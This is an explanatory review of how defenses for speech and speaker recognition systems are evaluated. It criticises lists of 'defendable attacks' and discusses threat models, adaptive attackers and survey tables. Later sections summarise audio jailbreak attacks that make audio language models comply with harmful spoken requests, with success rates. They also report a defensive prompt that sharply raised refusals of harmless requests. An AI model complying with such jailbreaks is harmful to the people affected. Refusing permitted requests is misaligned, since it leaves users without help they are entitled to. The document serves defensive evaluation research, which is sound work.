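# How defenses for speech systems are judged by the attacks they claim to resist

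## What it means to say that a speech defense resists an attack

A speech defense is a method for keeping a voice-driven system accurate when someone feeds it audio designed to mislead it. These systems do either speech recognition, which turns speech into text for dictation programs and voice assistants, or speaker recognition, which works out who is talking. Speaker recognition either picks one person out of an enrolled group (identification) or checks a claimed identity (verification), which some banks do to authenticate customers over the phone. Researchers have shown that an attacker can cause errors in the neural networks behind both kinds of system, and they have proposed many defenses. A paper on a new defense usually names the attacks that failed against it in the paper's experiments, and readers compare defenses by those lists.

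*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) includes a formal criterion called "defendable attacks", which counts the attacks that experiments have shown a defense to resist. The more attacks a defense can resist, the more effective it is considered. However, the paper sets no level at which an attack counts as resisted, and the researchers who propose a defense normally choose the attacks it is tested against.

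### From microphone to output

Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) describe in *SoK* how a typical speech recognition system processes a recording. A preprocessing step first picks out the stretches that contain speech and filters out high frequencies. The system then cuts the audio into overlapping frames, usually 20 milliseconds long, and reduces each frame to a short row of numbers called features. The most common method for computing features imitates human hearing. A neural network takes the features and returns a probability for every letter in each frame. Because people stretch their sounds over several frames, the raw output for the word "lock" may look like "llo-ockk". A decoder then searches for the most probable wording.

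Speaker recognition has the same stages up to and including the network but needs no decoder. In verification, a customer first enrolls by recording a few utterances, which the network condenses into a vector that serves as a numerical voiceprint. When someone later claims to be that customer, the system computes a vector from the new recording and accepts the claim if its similarity to the stored one exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold keeps out more impostors but also rejects more genuine customers. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes essentially the same scheme for current systems, some of which now take their features from large pretrained speech models.

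An adversarial example is a recording that someone has deliberately altered so that the system makes an error while a human listener hears nothing suspicious, or hears something else. The altered recording is usually written x + δ, where x is the original and δ is a small change. Most published attacks are optimization-based, meaning they search for a harmful δ, usually guided by the model's gradients, which show how the output would change if each point of the waveform moved slightly. Signal-processing attacks skip this search and exploit the way filters and feature extraction process sound.

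In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked Mozilla's implementation of DeepSpeech, a speech recognition network. For each of 100 recordings, they chose ten wrong transcriptions at random and made DeepSpeech output the wording they wanted every time. The altered recordings were over 99.9% similar to the originals. The added sound was on average 31 decibels quieter than the recording, roughly the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking.

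Kreuk, Adi and colleagues (2018) reported a comparable failure in speaker verification in *Fooling End-to-end Speaker Verification with Adversarial Examples*. On YOHO, a collection of recorded speech, one of their networks wrongly accepted 4.88% of false identity claims before the attack and 94.63% during it. To test whether people could hear the change, they played listeners an original and an altered recording, then one of the two again, and asked which it was. Listeners were right 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

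### Three families of defense

Adversarial training means training the model on attacked examples so that it learns to handle them. Bai and colleagues point out that developers have to generate examples and retrain separately for each model they want to protect. Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) write in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* that the benefit typically extends only to the kinds and sizes of change that the model saw in training. Abdullah and colleagues say adversarial training can also reduce accuracy on ordinary speech, and they doubt that it helps against signal-processing attacks. In those attacks, feature extraction can produce nearly the same features from the altered and ordinary recordings, which leaves the model little to learn from.

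Purification alters the incoming audio, rather than the model, to try to remove the harmful change before the model receives it. Early purifiers filtered the sound or added noise. Later ones compress and decompress it, or use a diffusion model, a network that adds noise to the recording and then removes it step by step. Bai and colleagues found that most of the protection comes from the added noise, which masks the attacker's change. They built a faster purifier that predicts a suitable noise for each recording and can skip the removal.

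Detectors, the remaining family of defenses, flag suspicious audio and refuse it. One detector for speaker verification hides selected parts of the recording and compares the voiceprints from before and after, which tend to differ more when someone has tampered with the audio. A detector needs its own threshold, and a threshold that suits one model or type of recording may not suit another.

These families call for different measurements. The most direct is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. For speech recognition, many papers instead report the word error rate, which is the number of inserted, deleted and substituted words divided by the number of words actually spoken. Insertions can push it above 100%. Work on verification often uses the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the false acceptance and false rejection rates are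 equal. For detectors, the natural measures are the share of attacks caught and the share of benign recordings wrongly rejected. No formula converts one of these metrics into another. Lan and colleagues give the example of two defenses that were tested against the same attack but cannot be compared because their results were reported in different metrics.

### Threat models

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) defines a threat model as the conditions under which a defense should hold, stated as assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The guide deals mostly with image classifiers, but this definition applies unchanged to speech systems. It treats the threat model as part of the defense, because a claim of resistance without one is either impossible to falsify or trivially false. The claim is trivially false if it covers attackers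 with no limits, since they could substitute a different recording.

An untargeted attack aims for any error, such as making an assistant transcribe "lock" as any other word, while a targeted attack aims for one particular output, such as "open". A white-box attacker has the complete model, a grey-box attacker knows some of its parts, and a black-box attacker can do little more than send audio in and read the result. Abdullah and colleagues add a "no-box" setting for an attacker who cannot even see the result, such as a caller trying to evade automated telephone surveillance.

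An attacker's capabilities include the number of queries they can make and the size of the change they can make to the audio (the budget). For speech systems, it also matters whether the audio enters as a file (over-line), through a loudspeaker (over-air) or through a phone network (over-telephone). A file arrives intact, but rooms, microphones and phone compression distort the attacker's change. Carlini and Wagner's perfect score came from a white-box attacker who fed in files.

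### What a complete claim has to name

Prescott and colleagues report figures that show how little "resists attack A" conveys by itself. They ran projected gradient descent, a standard optimization-based attack, against two undefended speech recognition models, Whisper and wav2vec 2.0. The attack's budget is the largest change allowed at any point of the waveform, as a fraction of the recording's peak. As a control, they added random noise within the same limits.

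| Budget | Whisper, random noise | Whisper, attack | wav2vec 2.0, random noise | wav2vec 2.0, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 5.28% | 6.75% | 3.89% | 5.77% |
| 0.001 | 5.21% | 38.46% | 3.89% | 10.06% |
| 0.005 | 5.51% | 76.78% | 4.02% | 17.38% |
| 0.01 | 5.60% | 82.09% | 4.43% | 23.23% |
| 0.02 | 6.14% | 95.52% | 5.23% | 34.12% |

The entries are word error rates; on untouched audio Whisper scored 5.25% and wav2vec 2.0 scored 3.94%. With no defense, Whisper "resists" the attack at the smallest budget but gets almost everything wrong at the largest. At a budget of 0.001, the same attack leaves Whisper with nearly four times the error rate of wav2vec 2.0, so a claim of resistance has to name the system as well as the budget. When Prescott and colleagues passed the attacked audio through heavy MP3 compression, Whisper's error rate fell from 38.46% to 19.59%, but that of wav2vec 2.0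 rose from 10.06% to 17.51%. Whether this attack belongs on the list of defendable attacks for MP3 compression therefore depends on the model.

Even the Whisper result is ambiguous. The error rate halved but remained almost four times the rate on clean speech, and whether that counts as resistance depends on a threshold for success that someone has to set beforehand. It can also depend on the metric. Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful only if the transcript matched the target phrase exactly. In a second experiment, they produced quieter changes to the audio that worked against a simple decoder. With a more thorough decoder, the transcripts often came closer to the target than to the original words without matching it exactly. Those attempts failed by their rule, even though the speaker's words were transcribed wrongly. The word error rate can also mislead. If "lock the front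 door" becomes "unlock the front door", only one word in four is wrong, but the attacker has obtained the intended command.

The attacker's knowledge of the model affects the results just as much. Kreuk and colleagues reached 94.63% false acceptances with full access to the network. When they computed the changes on a network that used different features and tested the resulting audio on the target, false acceptances rose from 16% to 46%. Part of the gap has another cause, since in the full-access test they altered the features directly and did not have to turn them back into sound. Carlini and colleagues warn that the attack's settings, such as the number of search steps, can also change success rates by an order of magnitude. They advise evaluators to double the number of steps and confirm that the attack does no better.

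"EnCodec resists projected gradient descent" summarizes one of Prescott and colleagues' results but leaves out all of its conditions. In the test, EnCodec, a neural network that compresses audio, processes English read speech before Whisper's base model transcribes it. An attacker who ignores EnCodec runs 100 steps of projected gradient descent with a budget of 0.001 and submits the result as a file. The word error rate is 10.53% with EnCodec and 38.46% without it.

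### What tests can refute and what they cannot establish

Write R(D, A) for the success rate of attack A against defense D, and let T be the set of all attacks that the threat model allows. What matters to a defender is the worst case, the highest success rate that any allowed attack can reach:

R\*(D) = sup R(D, A), over all A in T

Nobody can run every attack in T. An evaluation covers a handful, A₁ to Aₙ, and because these all belong to T,

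R\*(D) ≥ max { R(D, A₁), …, R(D, Aₙ) }

Suppose three attacks succeed 0%, 2% and 5% of the time. The worst-case success rate is then at least 5%, but it could be much higher, because a fourth attack within the same threat model may succeed 90% of the time. The third result would refute a claim that no allowed attack succeeds more than 3% of the time. All three results are consistent with a limit of 10%, but they don't establish it, because they would be the same if the fourth attack existed and nobody had tried it.

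Carlini and colleagues recommend checking, for each input, whether any of the attacks worked, which can give a somewhat tighter bound from the same data. If the 2% and the 5% are different recordings, an attacker who can try all three methods on each recording will succeed on 7%.

Average accuracy on a random sample of recordings is an unbiased estimate of accuracy on all of them, but risk measured with one particular attack can only underestimate the true risk, as Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) show in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. They call the gap between the true and the measured risk "obscurity", and it can arise when a model has many weaknesses that the chosen attack is bad at finding. Their cases come from image recognition. PixelDefend, a purification method, kept 75% accuracy under the attacks of its original evaluation but less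 than 10% under stronger ones. An adversarially trained model started at only 47% on the same images, but the stronger attacks did not lower that figure, so the original tests had ranked the two defenses in the wrong order.

*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests an adversarially trained version of Whisper's small speech recognition model, which has a word error rate of 5.72% on clean speech. Five existing attacks raised the rate to 6.11%, 8.69%, 9.38%, 16.20% and 30.29%. An author who tested only the three mildest could honestly have listed all of them as defendable. A sixth attack, designed by Liao and colleagues, raised the rate to 71.26%, even though they computed it on an undefended copy of Whisper without access to the defended model.

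Existing defenses mostly assume that an attacker adds a small amount of noise to the waveform, and the new attack changes the audio in another way. Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack outside the stated threat model does not break a defense, since the defenders never claimed to withstand it. The 71.26% result is therefore compatible with a narrow claim of resistance to small additive changes, but it contradicts the broader impression a reader might take from five resisted attacks, that the model is hard to fool.

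For these reasons, resisting more attacks does not necessarily mean that a defense is better. Two defenses with the same weaknesses can have lists of different lengths because one team ran six attacks and the other ran two. Researchers can also lengthen a list with little effort by including near-duplicates. For example, the basic iterative method and projected gradient descent often appear as separate entries, but they are almost the same procedure apart from a random starting point. A long list is still some evidence for a defense, because each test could have exposed a weakness. How strong that evidence is depends on whether the attacks would have found the weaknesses if they existed, a question that Uesato and colleagues apply to any evaluation. Only a mathematical proof can set an upper bound on the worst case, and proofs also have limits.

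### Attackers who know the defense

An attacker's knowledge of the defense is separate from their knowledge of the model. A non-adaptive attacker knows nothing about the defense and designs attacks against the undefended system. An adaptive attacker knows the full defense, including its parameters, and designs attacks against the defended system.

Security engineers generally assume the second attacker. They follow a principle that Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883, now basic to cryptography, that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Carlini and colleagues apply it to machine learning because they think it unreasonable to expect a defense's algorithm to stay secret. Defenders may still keep a small piece of information secret, like a cryptographic key, if they can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. A purifier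 that draws fresh random noise for each recording meets both conditions, so long as the attacker is assumed to know how it draws the noise. A fixed random quantity added to every output fails the second condition, because an attacker can recover it by comparing the outputs with what they should have been.

Both Lan and colleagues and Abdullah and colleagues call resistance to non-adaptive attacks the minimum that a workable defense must achieve. As the inequality above shows, an adaptive attacker's worst case is at least as bad for the defender, because he can ignore what he knows and use any attack open to a non-adaptive attacker. A defense that fails against a non-adaptive attacker therefore fails against an adaptive one too. Stopping a non-adaptive attack shows only that a change computed for a different, undefended system did not survive the defense. Carlini and colleagues go further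 and see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defense, except to show that a defense cannot stop even him.

Lan and colleagues' definition of defendable attacks is less strict and allows results of either kind. The two kinds of result can differ greatly. In Prescott and colleagues' experiments with neural audio compression, medium settings gave the best protection when the attacker ignored the compression. A first adaptive attack, which accounted for the compression only crudely, appeared to leave much of that protection intact. A second, which imitated the compression more closely, produced substantially higher error rates at strong and medium compression and removed most of the medium settings' advantage.

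## What survey tables record, and what they leave out

Readers often find the list of attacks a defense resists in a survey, where one table row summarizes a whole paper. Lan and colleagues' table of speaker recognition defenses has eight entries from seven papers, because one paper proposed two defenses. For each defense, the table lists the attacks it can resist and rates its "generality" as high, medium or low. They define generality as the ability to resist different attack methods.

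| Defense | Generality | Defendable attacks | Adaptive test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting among randomly altered copies | High | Basic iterative method | Yes |
| Resynthesis with a neural vocoder | High | Basic iterative method | No |
| Cascaded self-supervised models | High | Basic iterative method | Yes |
| Spatial smoothing | High | Projected gradient descent | No |
| Adversarial regularization | Medium | Fast gradient sign method, local distributional smoothness | No |
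| Separate detection network | Medium | Basic iterative method, Jacobian-based saliency map attack | No |
| Adversarial separation network | Medium | Fast gradient sign method, momentum attack, projected gradient descent, decoupled direction and norm | No |
| Adversarial training | Low | Projected gradient descent | No |

The four defenses rated high have one attack listed each, while the three rated medium have two, two and four. The attacks are also closely related. The basic iterative method and projected gradient descent are almost the same procedure, and the fast gradient sign method takes one step where they take many. These three account for 9 of the 13 listings.

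The ratings and the lists disagree because they rest on different kinds of evidence. Lan and colleagues give a high rating to any defense designed without reference to a particular attack. They call such a defense attack-agnostic and reason that it can "theoretically" resist any attack. A defense that learns from attacked examples gets a medium rating if it also works against other attacks and a low rating if it doesn't. The attack column contains only attacks that somebody ran. A team whose defense learns from one attack has to run a second to show that the benefit carries over, but a team whose defense needs no attacked examples has less reason to run another, which probably explains why the lists for attack-agnostic defenses are short.

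Two entries show how much the rating depends on design. Spatial smoothing, which averages neighboring input values, and adversarial training come from the same paper, and the only attack listed for either is projected gradient descent. Both protected a fake-speech detector that guards a verification system, rather than the system itself. Smoothing restored accuracy under attack to 93.95% and adversarial training restored it to 98.60%, yet smoothing has a high rating and adversarial training a low one. Lan and colleagues mention no test of either defense against a second attack, so in effect they assume that smoothing would pass such a test and adversarial training would fail it.

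### The argument from design

In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021) focused on purification rather than adversarial training, whose benefit may not carry over to new attacks. They wrote that the main advantage of purification is that the defender needs no information about the types of attack an adversary can use.

A defense trained on examples of one attack may come to depend on features specific to that attack. According to the argument for broad resistance, an attack-agnostic defense cannot have this dependence because it was not trained on such examples, so if it stops one attack, it should stop the others as well.

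The worry about learning from examples is well founded, and the argument rules out one known cause of narrow coverage. Żelasko and colleagues claim little more than that, and they tested their defenses against several attacks. A survey overstates the result when it treats the absence of one weakness as resistance to every attack.

Attack-agnostic defenses are also only partly independent of information about attacks, because their designers must choose settings, and those settings suit some attacks better than others. One of Żelasko and colleagues' defenses adds random noise to mask the attacker's change. They chose a standard deviation of 0.01 because 0.001 had little effect and 0.1 pushed the word error rate to 70% or more. Noise can mask a change only if it is loud enough relative to that change, so choosing any fixed level means assuming something about the size of the attack. Lan and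 colleagues note that the voting defense also depends on parameters that are difficult to select.

The weakest step is generalizing from one attack to all the others. A defense might stop some attacks and miss others because it was trained on a particular attack, but also because any way of processing audio removes some kinds of change and preserves others, whether or not its designers had an attack in mind.

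Żelasko and colleagues' results support this. They used a vocoder, a network that rebuilds a waveform from a spectrogram, which is a compressed record of the energy in each frequency band over time. They trained it on 100,000 utterances from a collection of English read speech, none of them attacked. They then placed it in front of two speech recognition models, DeepSpeech 2 and a newer one built with the Espresso toolkit, and attacked 100 test recordings. In the results below, the attacker ignored the vocoder and had a budget of 0.01.

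| Model | Fast gradient sign method, no defense | Fast gradient sign method, vocoder | Projected gradient descent, no defense | Projected gradient descent, vocoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech 2 | 77.9% | 73.8% | 97.5% | 38.4% |
| Espresso | 65.3% | 11.2% | 22.6% | 19.6% |

On ordinary speech with the vocoder in place, DeepSpeech 2 had a word error rate of 14.1% and Espresso 5.3%. For DeepSpeech 2, the vocoder undid about two thirds of the damage from projected gradient descent and almost none of the damage from the fast gradient sign method. For Espresso it was the other way round. A survey with a yes-or-no column could list the same defense as working against either attack, depending on which model the researchers used.

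The size of the change and the attacker's knowledge of the vocoder also matter. At a budget of 0.1, the word error rate was above 97% for both models and both attacks, even with the vocoder. In a test on DeepSpeech 2 that combined the vocoder with noise during training, projected gradient descent produced a word error rate of 32.1% when the attacker ignored the vocoder and 76.7% when they accounted for it.

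The argument looks even weaker for attacks that, unlike these, don't follow the model's gradients. Some signal-processing attacks make a recording sound like noise to people while leaving its features almost intact. A vocoder that works from similar features would probably preserve what the attacker needs. The vocoder defense in Lan and colleagues' table is a detector that rebuilds each recording and checks whether its similarity to the enrolled voice has changed. If the rebuilt recording keeps those features, the detector may measure little change.

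Whether it would fail in this way is unknown, because none of the surveyed papers tried it. Lan and colleagues write that they "cannot judge" whether current defenses can stop signal-processing attacks. This is hard to reconcile with a rating that they define as the ability to resist any attack.

### Two cells out of twelve

The experiments covered few of the possible combinations of attack conditions. Attacks on speaker recognition can use two broad mechanisms (optimization-based and signal-processing), take three routes (over-line, over-air and over-telephone), and come from attackers who either know the defense or don't, which makes 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations.

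All eight entries in the table involve optimization-based attacks supplied as audio files by an attacker who did not know the defense. The researchers also tested voting and the cascaded models against an attacker who knew the defense. The experiments therefore fill two of the twelve cells.

The other cells are empty even though attacks were available to test. Lan and colleagues also compare nine attack papers, which include signal-processing attacks by all three routes and optimization-based attacks over-line and over-air. If we ignore what the attacker knows about the defense, attack researchers had covered five of the six combinations of mechanism and route, while defense researchers had covered one. Even within optimization-based attacks, Lan and colleagues note two prominent omissions. No defense had been tested against AdvPulse, which works through a loudspeaker up to three meters away,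 or FakeBob, which succeeded up to 99% of the time without access to the model's internals. They fill part of the grid by inference, arguing that a defense that stops attacks over-line will also stop attacks that lose quality over-air or over-telephone.

The count gives every cell equal weight, although some matter more than others. A bank that verifies callers by voice would care most about the four over-telephone cells, and the table has no experiments in any of them. The count also overstates coverage, because a single test is enough to fill a cell. If the grid also divided attacks by budget, goal or the attacker's knowledge of the model, a smaller share of its cells would be filled.

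### What one entry can stand for

Even when a defense has been tested against an attack, the attack's name doesn't show how well the defense worked. Adversarial regularization, for example, trains a model on the worst inputs it can find near each training recording. The verification system had an equal error rate of 4.87% before the attack, 11.89% under attack and 8.31% under attack with the defense. The defense undid about half of the increase in error, and Lan and colleagues call its performance "not good enough", yet they credit it with two defendable attacks. They credit the vocoder detector with only one, although it classified 99.76% of recordings correctly. Under the rule that a defense is more effective if it resists more attacks, adversarial regularization would rank above the vocoder detector.

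The table gives these error rates in separate columns, so a careful reader can recover the degree of protection. Comparing defenses by the names or number of attacks listed for them leaves that information out.

The name of an attack is an equally poor guide to how hard the test was. Lan and colleagues list the basic iterative method for four defenses, and for three of them they also give the equal error rate of the undefended system. The attack raised that rate from below 9% to 39.87% in the test of the separate detection network, 66.02% in the test of the cascaded models and 99.33% in the test of the vocoder detector. (A rate above 50% is possible because an attack can make impostors score higher than genuine speakers.) Differences between the systems and the recordings may explain part of the spread, but the three defenses clearly faced very different amounts of damage despite having the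 same entry.

One table entry can also cover two different results. With the cascaded models in place, the equal error rate was 22.94% when the attacker did not know the defense and 40.69% when they did. Both results appear under the same attack name, and they count as one success in a tally of defendable attacks.

The term "defendable attacks" is also ambiguous. Lan and colleagues define it as attacks that a defense has resisted, but in their proposals for future research they use it for the attacks that evaluators run to measure a defense. An attack that beats the defense would count only in the second sense, so the length of the list could be the number of attacks the defense resisted or the number it was tested against.

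The table has no column for attacks that a defense failed to stop. A team that tested its defense against five attacks and reported success against two would have the same entry as a team that tested against only those two.

### Question marks and group labels

Abdullah and colleagues were more open about missing information. Their table covers five defenses, none of which appears in Lan and colleagues' survey, and four of them try to tell a live human voice from a loudspeaker. Of the table's 55 cells, 23 contain a question mark, which means that the paper on the defense gives no information. Eighteen of those 23 are among the 20 cells in four columns, which record whether the defense works for speech recognition, whether it works for speaker identification, and how much it increases the resources and audible distortion an attack requires.

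The cross is less helpful because it means "does not work or has not been demonstrated". One of the five defenses, by Yang and colleagues, has a cross for speaker identification, and a reader can't tell whether it failed there or nobody tried it. On the website where Abdullah and colleagues keep an updated version, the legend swaps the meanings of the tick and the cross, so anyone who reads the printed table with the online legend will mistake successes for failures.

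Abdullah and colleagues' table of attacks is far more precise than their table of defenses. They wrote to the researchers behind each attack and used different symbols for different kinds of answer. Three symbols mark tests that the researchers had not run, and show whether they expected the attack to work, expected it to fail, or were unsure. For example, the table shows that Carlini and Wagner had not tried their attack on speaker identification and did not think it would work there. A plain cross means that nobody replied and that Abdullah and colleagues expected the attack to fail. The entry for Yang and colleagues' defense would be clear if the defense table used the same symbols.

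The attack type column in the defense table is also easy to mistake for a list of results. Abdullah and colleagues define it as the type of attack that a defense is "supposed to protect against", so it records what the designers intended.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, go further and give a single label to whole groups of defenses. They sort 30 papers into three rows by the place where the defense acts:

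- Ten papers describe defenses that act before the microphone. Their label is "universal".
- Fifteen describe defenses that act between the microphone and the recognition system. Their label is "specific".
- Five describe defenses inside the recognition system, and these are also "specific".

"Universal" has a narrow meaning here. Chen and colleagues divide a speech recognition system into modules, such as the microphone and the acoustic model, and call a defense generic if it covers attacks on several modules. The ten "universal" defenses check whether a sound comes from a person or a loudspeaker. They cannot stop an attack that enters as a file, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, and they work only at short distances. Every experiment in Lan and colleagues' table used files, so none of these defenses could have stopped those attacks.

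The two surveys also rate similar techniques in opposite ways. Lan and colleagues rate smoothing as highly general because they look at whether the designers relied on a particular attack, while Chen and colleagues put it in the "specific" group because they look at which modules it protects. Neither survey based its label on running a larger number of attacks.

Chen and colleagues justify the "universal" label by observing that, until then, every adversarial example that worked in the physical world had to come from a loudspeaker. That may not stay true. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on speaker recognition in which a live person talks through a plastic pipe that makes their voice resemble someone else's. The attack uses no electronics and succeeded 60% of the time. The pipe has no obvious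 use against speech recognition, which is the subject of Chen and colleagues' table, but a defense that checks for loudspeakers would have none to detect in this attack.

### How recent surveys record coverage

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 have no common way of recording what a defense resists. Kamel and colleagues searched the literature up to March 2026, screened 4,632 records and included 86 studies. The rows of their opening table are other surveys, not defenses, and ticks mark the families of attack each survey covers. The survey by Lan and colleagues, for instance, has a tick for adversarial attacks but none for data poisoning, deepfakes or attacks on fake-speech detectors. Kamel and colleagues leave a systematic treatment of defenses to a separate review, and they don't rerun any attacks under common conditions. They conclude, however, that existing countermeasures against fake speech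 are largely reactive and that adaptive attacks can bypass them.

*Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey about robots and other physical systems, classifies defenses for speech and speaker recognition by whether they screen the input or check the output, but doesn't state which attacks each one withstood. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), which is not specifically about speech, has separate columns for the attacks a defense addresses, its effectiveness and its limitations. Its entry for output perturbation, which alters a model's answers so that they reveal less about the model and its training data, lists two attacks, rates the defense "partially effective" against them and notes that adaptive attacks can get around it. This is still coarse, but it shows that a defense doesn't necessarily stop the attacks it is listed as addressing.

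*Challenges in Protection against Deepfakes in Speech* (Pal, Juvela and colleagues, 2026) uses a more detailed scheme. It compares ten methods that add a small change to a person's recordings so that voice-cloning software cannot imitate the speaker well. Here the attacker tries to remove the added change. The paper's table lists the operations each method is robust to, such as MP3 compression, resampling or a particular denoising program, along with the cloning models involved and how much knowledge of them the scenario assumes. These details make a claim much easier to check than a general label would.

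Some of the old problems remain. Three of the ten methods have only a dash under operations, which could mean that nobody tested them or that they failed. Pal and colleagues caution that many methods survive ordinary transmission but don't account for neural networks that can strip out the protection, so a method with a long list of ordinary operations can still have a serious weakness.

*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) replaces the list with measurements from an experiment on ten open-source models, giving each attack's success rate with and without two defenses. The survey covers attacks that use speech to make chatbots comply with harmful requests, not attacks that fool speech or speaker recognition systems, but the same format would suit those too. The strongest attack, which varies the way a request sounds, succeeded 45.8% of the time without a defense and 9.8%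 with the defense that worked better against attacks of this kind. For a related attack, the same defense cut the rate from 22.3% to 2.2%. A yes-or-no table would probably list the defense as effective against both attacks, without showing that one of them still succeeded about one time in ten.

### What the criterion is still good for

Lists of defendable attacks remain useful as an index of experiments. Lan and colleagues recorded the route and the attacker's knowledge next to each attack, and readers need those columns to count the empty cells. A researcher testing a defense can see which attacks others have run and which they have neglected, and a buyer can ask a vendor about a specific missing test. The lists also make claims about a defense easier to refute, since anyone who succeeds with a listed attack under the stated conditions has shown that the entry is wrong.

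The criterion would rank defenses better in its second sense, as a set of attacks that every defense has to face. Lan and colleagues recommend a common framework like this, with optimization-based and signal-processing attacks and agreed metrics. All lists would then be the same length, and defenses would differ only in their results. The table would have to mark each attack as resisted, not resisted or not tested, and give a figure for the first two. In the twelve-cell grid, spatial smoothing would have one figure, 93.95% accuracy against projected gradient descent, and eleven cells marked "not tested".

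## Authors' tests with existing attacks

Most entries on a list of defendable attacks come from one kind of experiment, which the team proposing the defense runs itself:

1. Choose some published attacks and a budget for each.
2. Run them against the undefended system and keep the altered recordings.
3. Put the defense in place and feed it the same recordings.
4. Compare the error rates with and without the defense.

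Testing a defense with existing attacks takes little work. Public software libraries contain the best-known attacks, the same altered recordings can be used to test several defenses, and nobody has to work out how to attack the defense itself. However, the attacker in such a test is non-adaptive, meaning that it doesn't adjust its attack to the defense. Joshi, Villalba and colleagues (2021) left these tests out of their evaluation in *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* because they "overestimate the efficacy of the defenses".

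With adversarial training, the defense is part of the model, so evaluators usually attack the retrained model directly instead of reusing old recordings.

### Controls

Żelasko and colleagues computed three word error rates for each defense. One measures ordinary speech with the defense in place. The other two measure attacked speech, first against what the speaker really said and then against the phrase the attacker wanted. These last two can give different verdicts, as they did for an attack that hides its changes beneath louder sounds and tries to produce a chosen phrase:

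| System | Error against the speaker's words | Error against the attacker's phrase |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech 2, no defense | 102.4% | 5.1% |
| DeepSpeech 2, vocoder | 48.0% | 101.8% |
| Espresso, no defense | 102.6% | 4.0% |
| Espresso, vocoder | 37.4% | 100.1% |

An error rate near 100% in the last column means that the attacker failed to get the target phrase transcribed. The vocoder's resistance to this attack is enough if the concern is a smart lock obeying a hidden command, but not for a transcription service, because the transcripts were still full of errors.

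Tests on ordinary speech show how much a defense harms recognition when there is no attack. Adding random noise to every recording raised Espresso's error rate on ordinary speech from 4.4% to 11.9%. Under the fast gradient sign method with a budget of 0.0001, Espresso's error rate was 4.7% without the noise and 13.2% with it, so the noise raised the error rate far more than the attack did. The noise helped only against larger changes to the recordings. At a budget of 0.01, it cut the error rate from 65.3% to 40.3%.

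A third control is random noise of the same size as the attacker's change. If the noise causes as many errors as the attack, the attack has only made the speech harder to hear and has not exploited any particular weakness.

Random noise can also serve as a control for the defense. In *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems*, Jati, Hsu and colleagues (2020) trained a network to identify 251 speakers. When they added white noise scaled to the attack's budget to the training recordings, accuracy on ordinary speech rose from 94% to 95%. Accuracy fell from 25% to 17% under the fast gradient sign method and stayed at zero under projected gradient descent. Adversarial training did help the same network, so it is unlikely to work simply by getting a model used to noise.

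### The undefended baseline

The attack's success without the defense is the easiest control to overlook, because researchers may assume that a published attack works. Results in *SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) show why it has to be measured each time. SARSteer protects audio language models, which are chatbots that accept speech, by shifting the model's internal activations in a direction associated with refusing. An attack succeeds if the model complies with a harmful spoken request.

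Lin and colleagues tested it mainly on two models, Qwen2-Audio and Kimi-Audio. The table gives attack success rates:

| Model | Input | No defense | SARSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | Plain spoken request | 51.6% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2-Audio | Request altered by projected gradient descent | 24.4% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2-Audio | Request with random noise | 27.2% | 7.2% |
| Kimi-Audio | Plain spoken request | 15.6% | 10.0% |
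| Kimi-Audio | Request reworded by a language model | 58.0% | 10.0% |
| Kimi-Audio | Request with an optimized ending | 14.0% | 6.0% |

Plain requests succeeded 51.6% of the time without a defense. Altering the audio cut that rate by more than half, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the alterations making the speech harder to understand. SARSteer then removed about 75% of the remaining successes, leaving a rate of 6.0%. Comparing only the first and last rates would overstate the defense's effect by crediting it with stopping 88% of the attacks.

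Against SARSteer, plain requests succeeded more often than requests altered by projected gradient descent (10.8% against 6.0%), so an attacker would do better to leave the audio unaltered. Random noise had a similar effect to the attack, but the two were not matched in size. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, while the attack could change no point by more than 0.005, so the noise was at least twice as strong.

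The optimized ending did not help the attacker either. It succeeded in seven of 50 trials (14.0%), slightly below the rate for plain requests. Of the four alterations in the table, only rewording made an undefended model more likely to comply. Lin and colleagues conclude that SARSteer works against five categories of attack, but some of the supporting tests used inputs weaker than an ordinary request.

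Chatbots also need a different check for side effects, because a model that refuses everything would stop every attack. A list of defendable attacks would not show how often the model refuses harmless requests. Lin and colleagues paired each harmful request with a harmless one in similar words. A defensive prompt from earlier work cut attack success on Qwen2-Audio from 51.6% to 12.0%, but it raised the share of harmless requests refused from 21.6% to 63.6%.

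### Training on one attack and testing on another

To find out whether a defense that learns from attacked examples also works against other attacks, researchers usually train it on one attack and test it on another.

Li and colleagues tested a separate detection network for speaker verification against two existing attacks. They trained it on the basic iterative method and tested it on the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, which changes the few input values that matter most to the output, and then swapped the two. According to Joshi and colleagues, the detector "fails for unseen attacks". This is hard to reconcile with Lan and colleagues' survey, which lists both attacks as defendable and gives the detector a medium generality rating, meant for defenses that also work against other attacks. The survey may have listed both attacks because the network caught each one after training on it,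 even though neither trained version resisted both.

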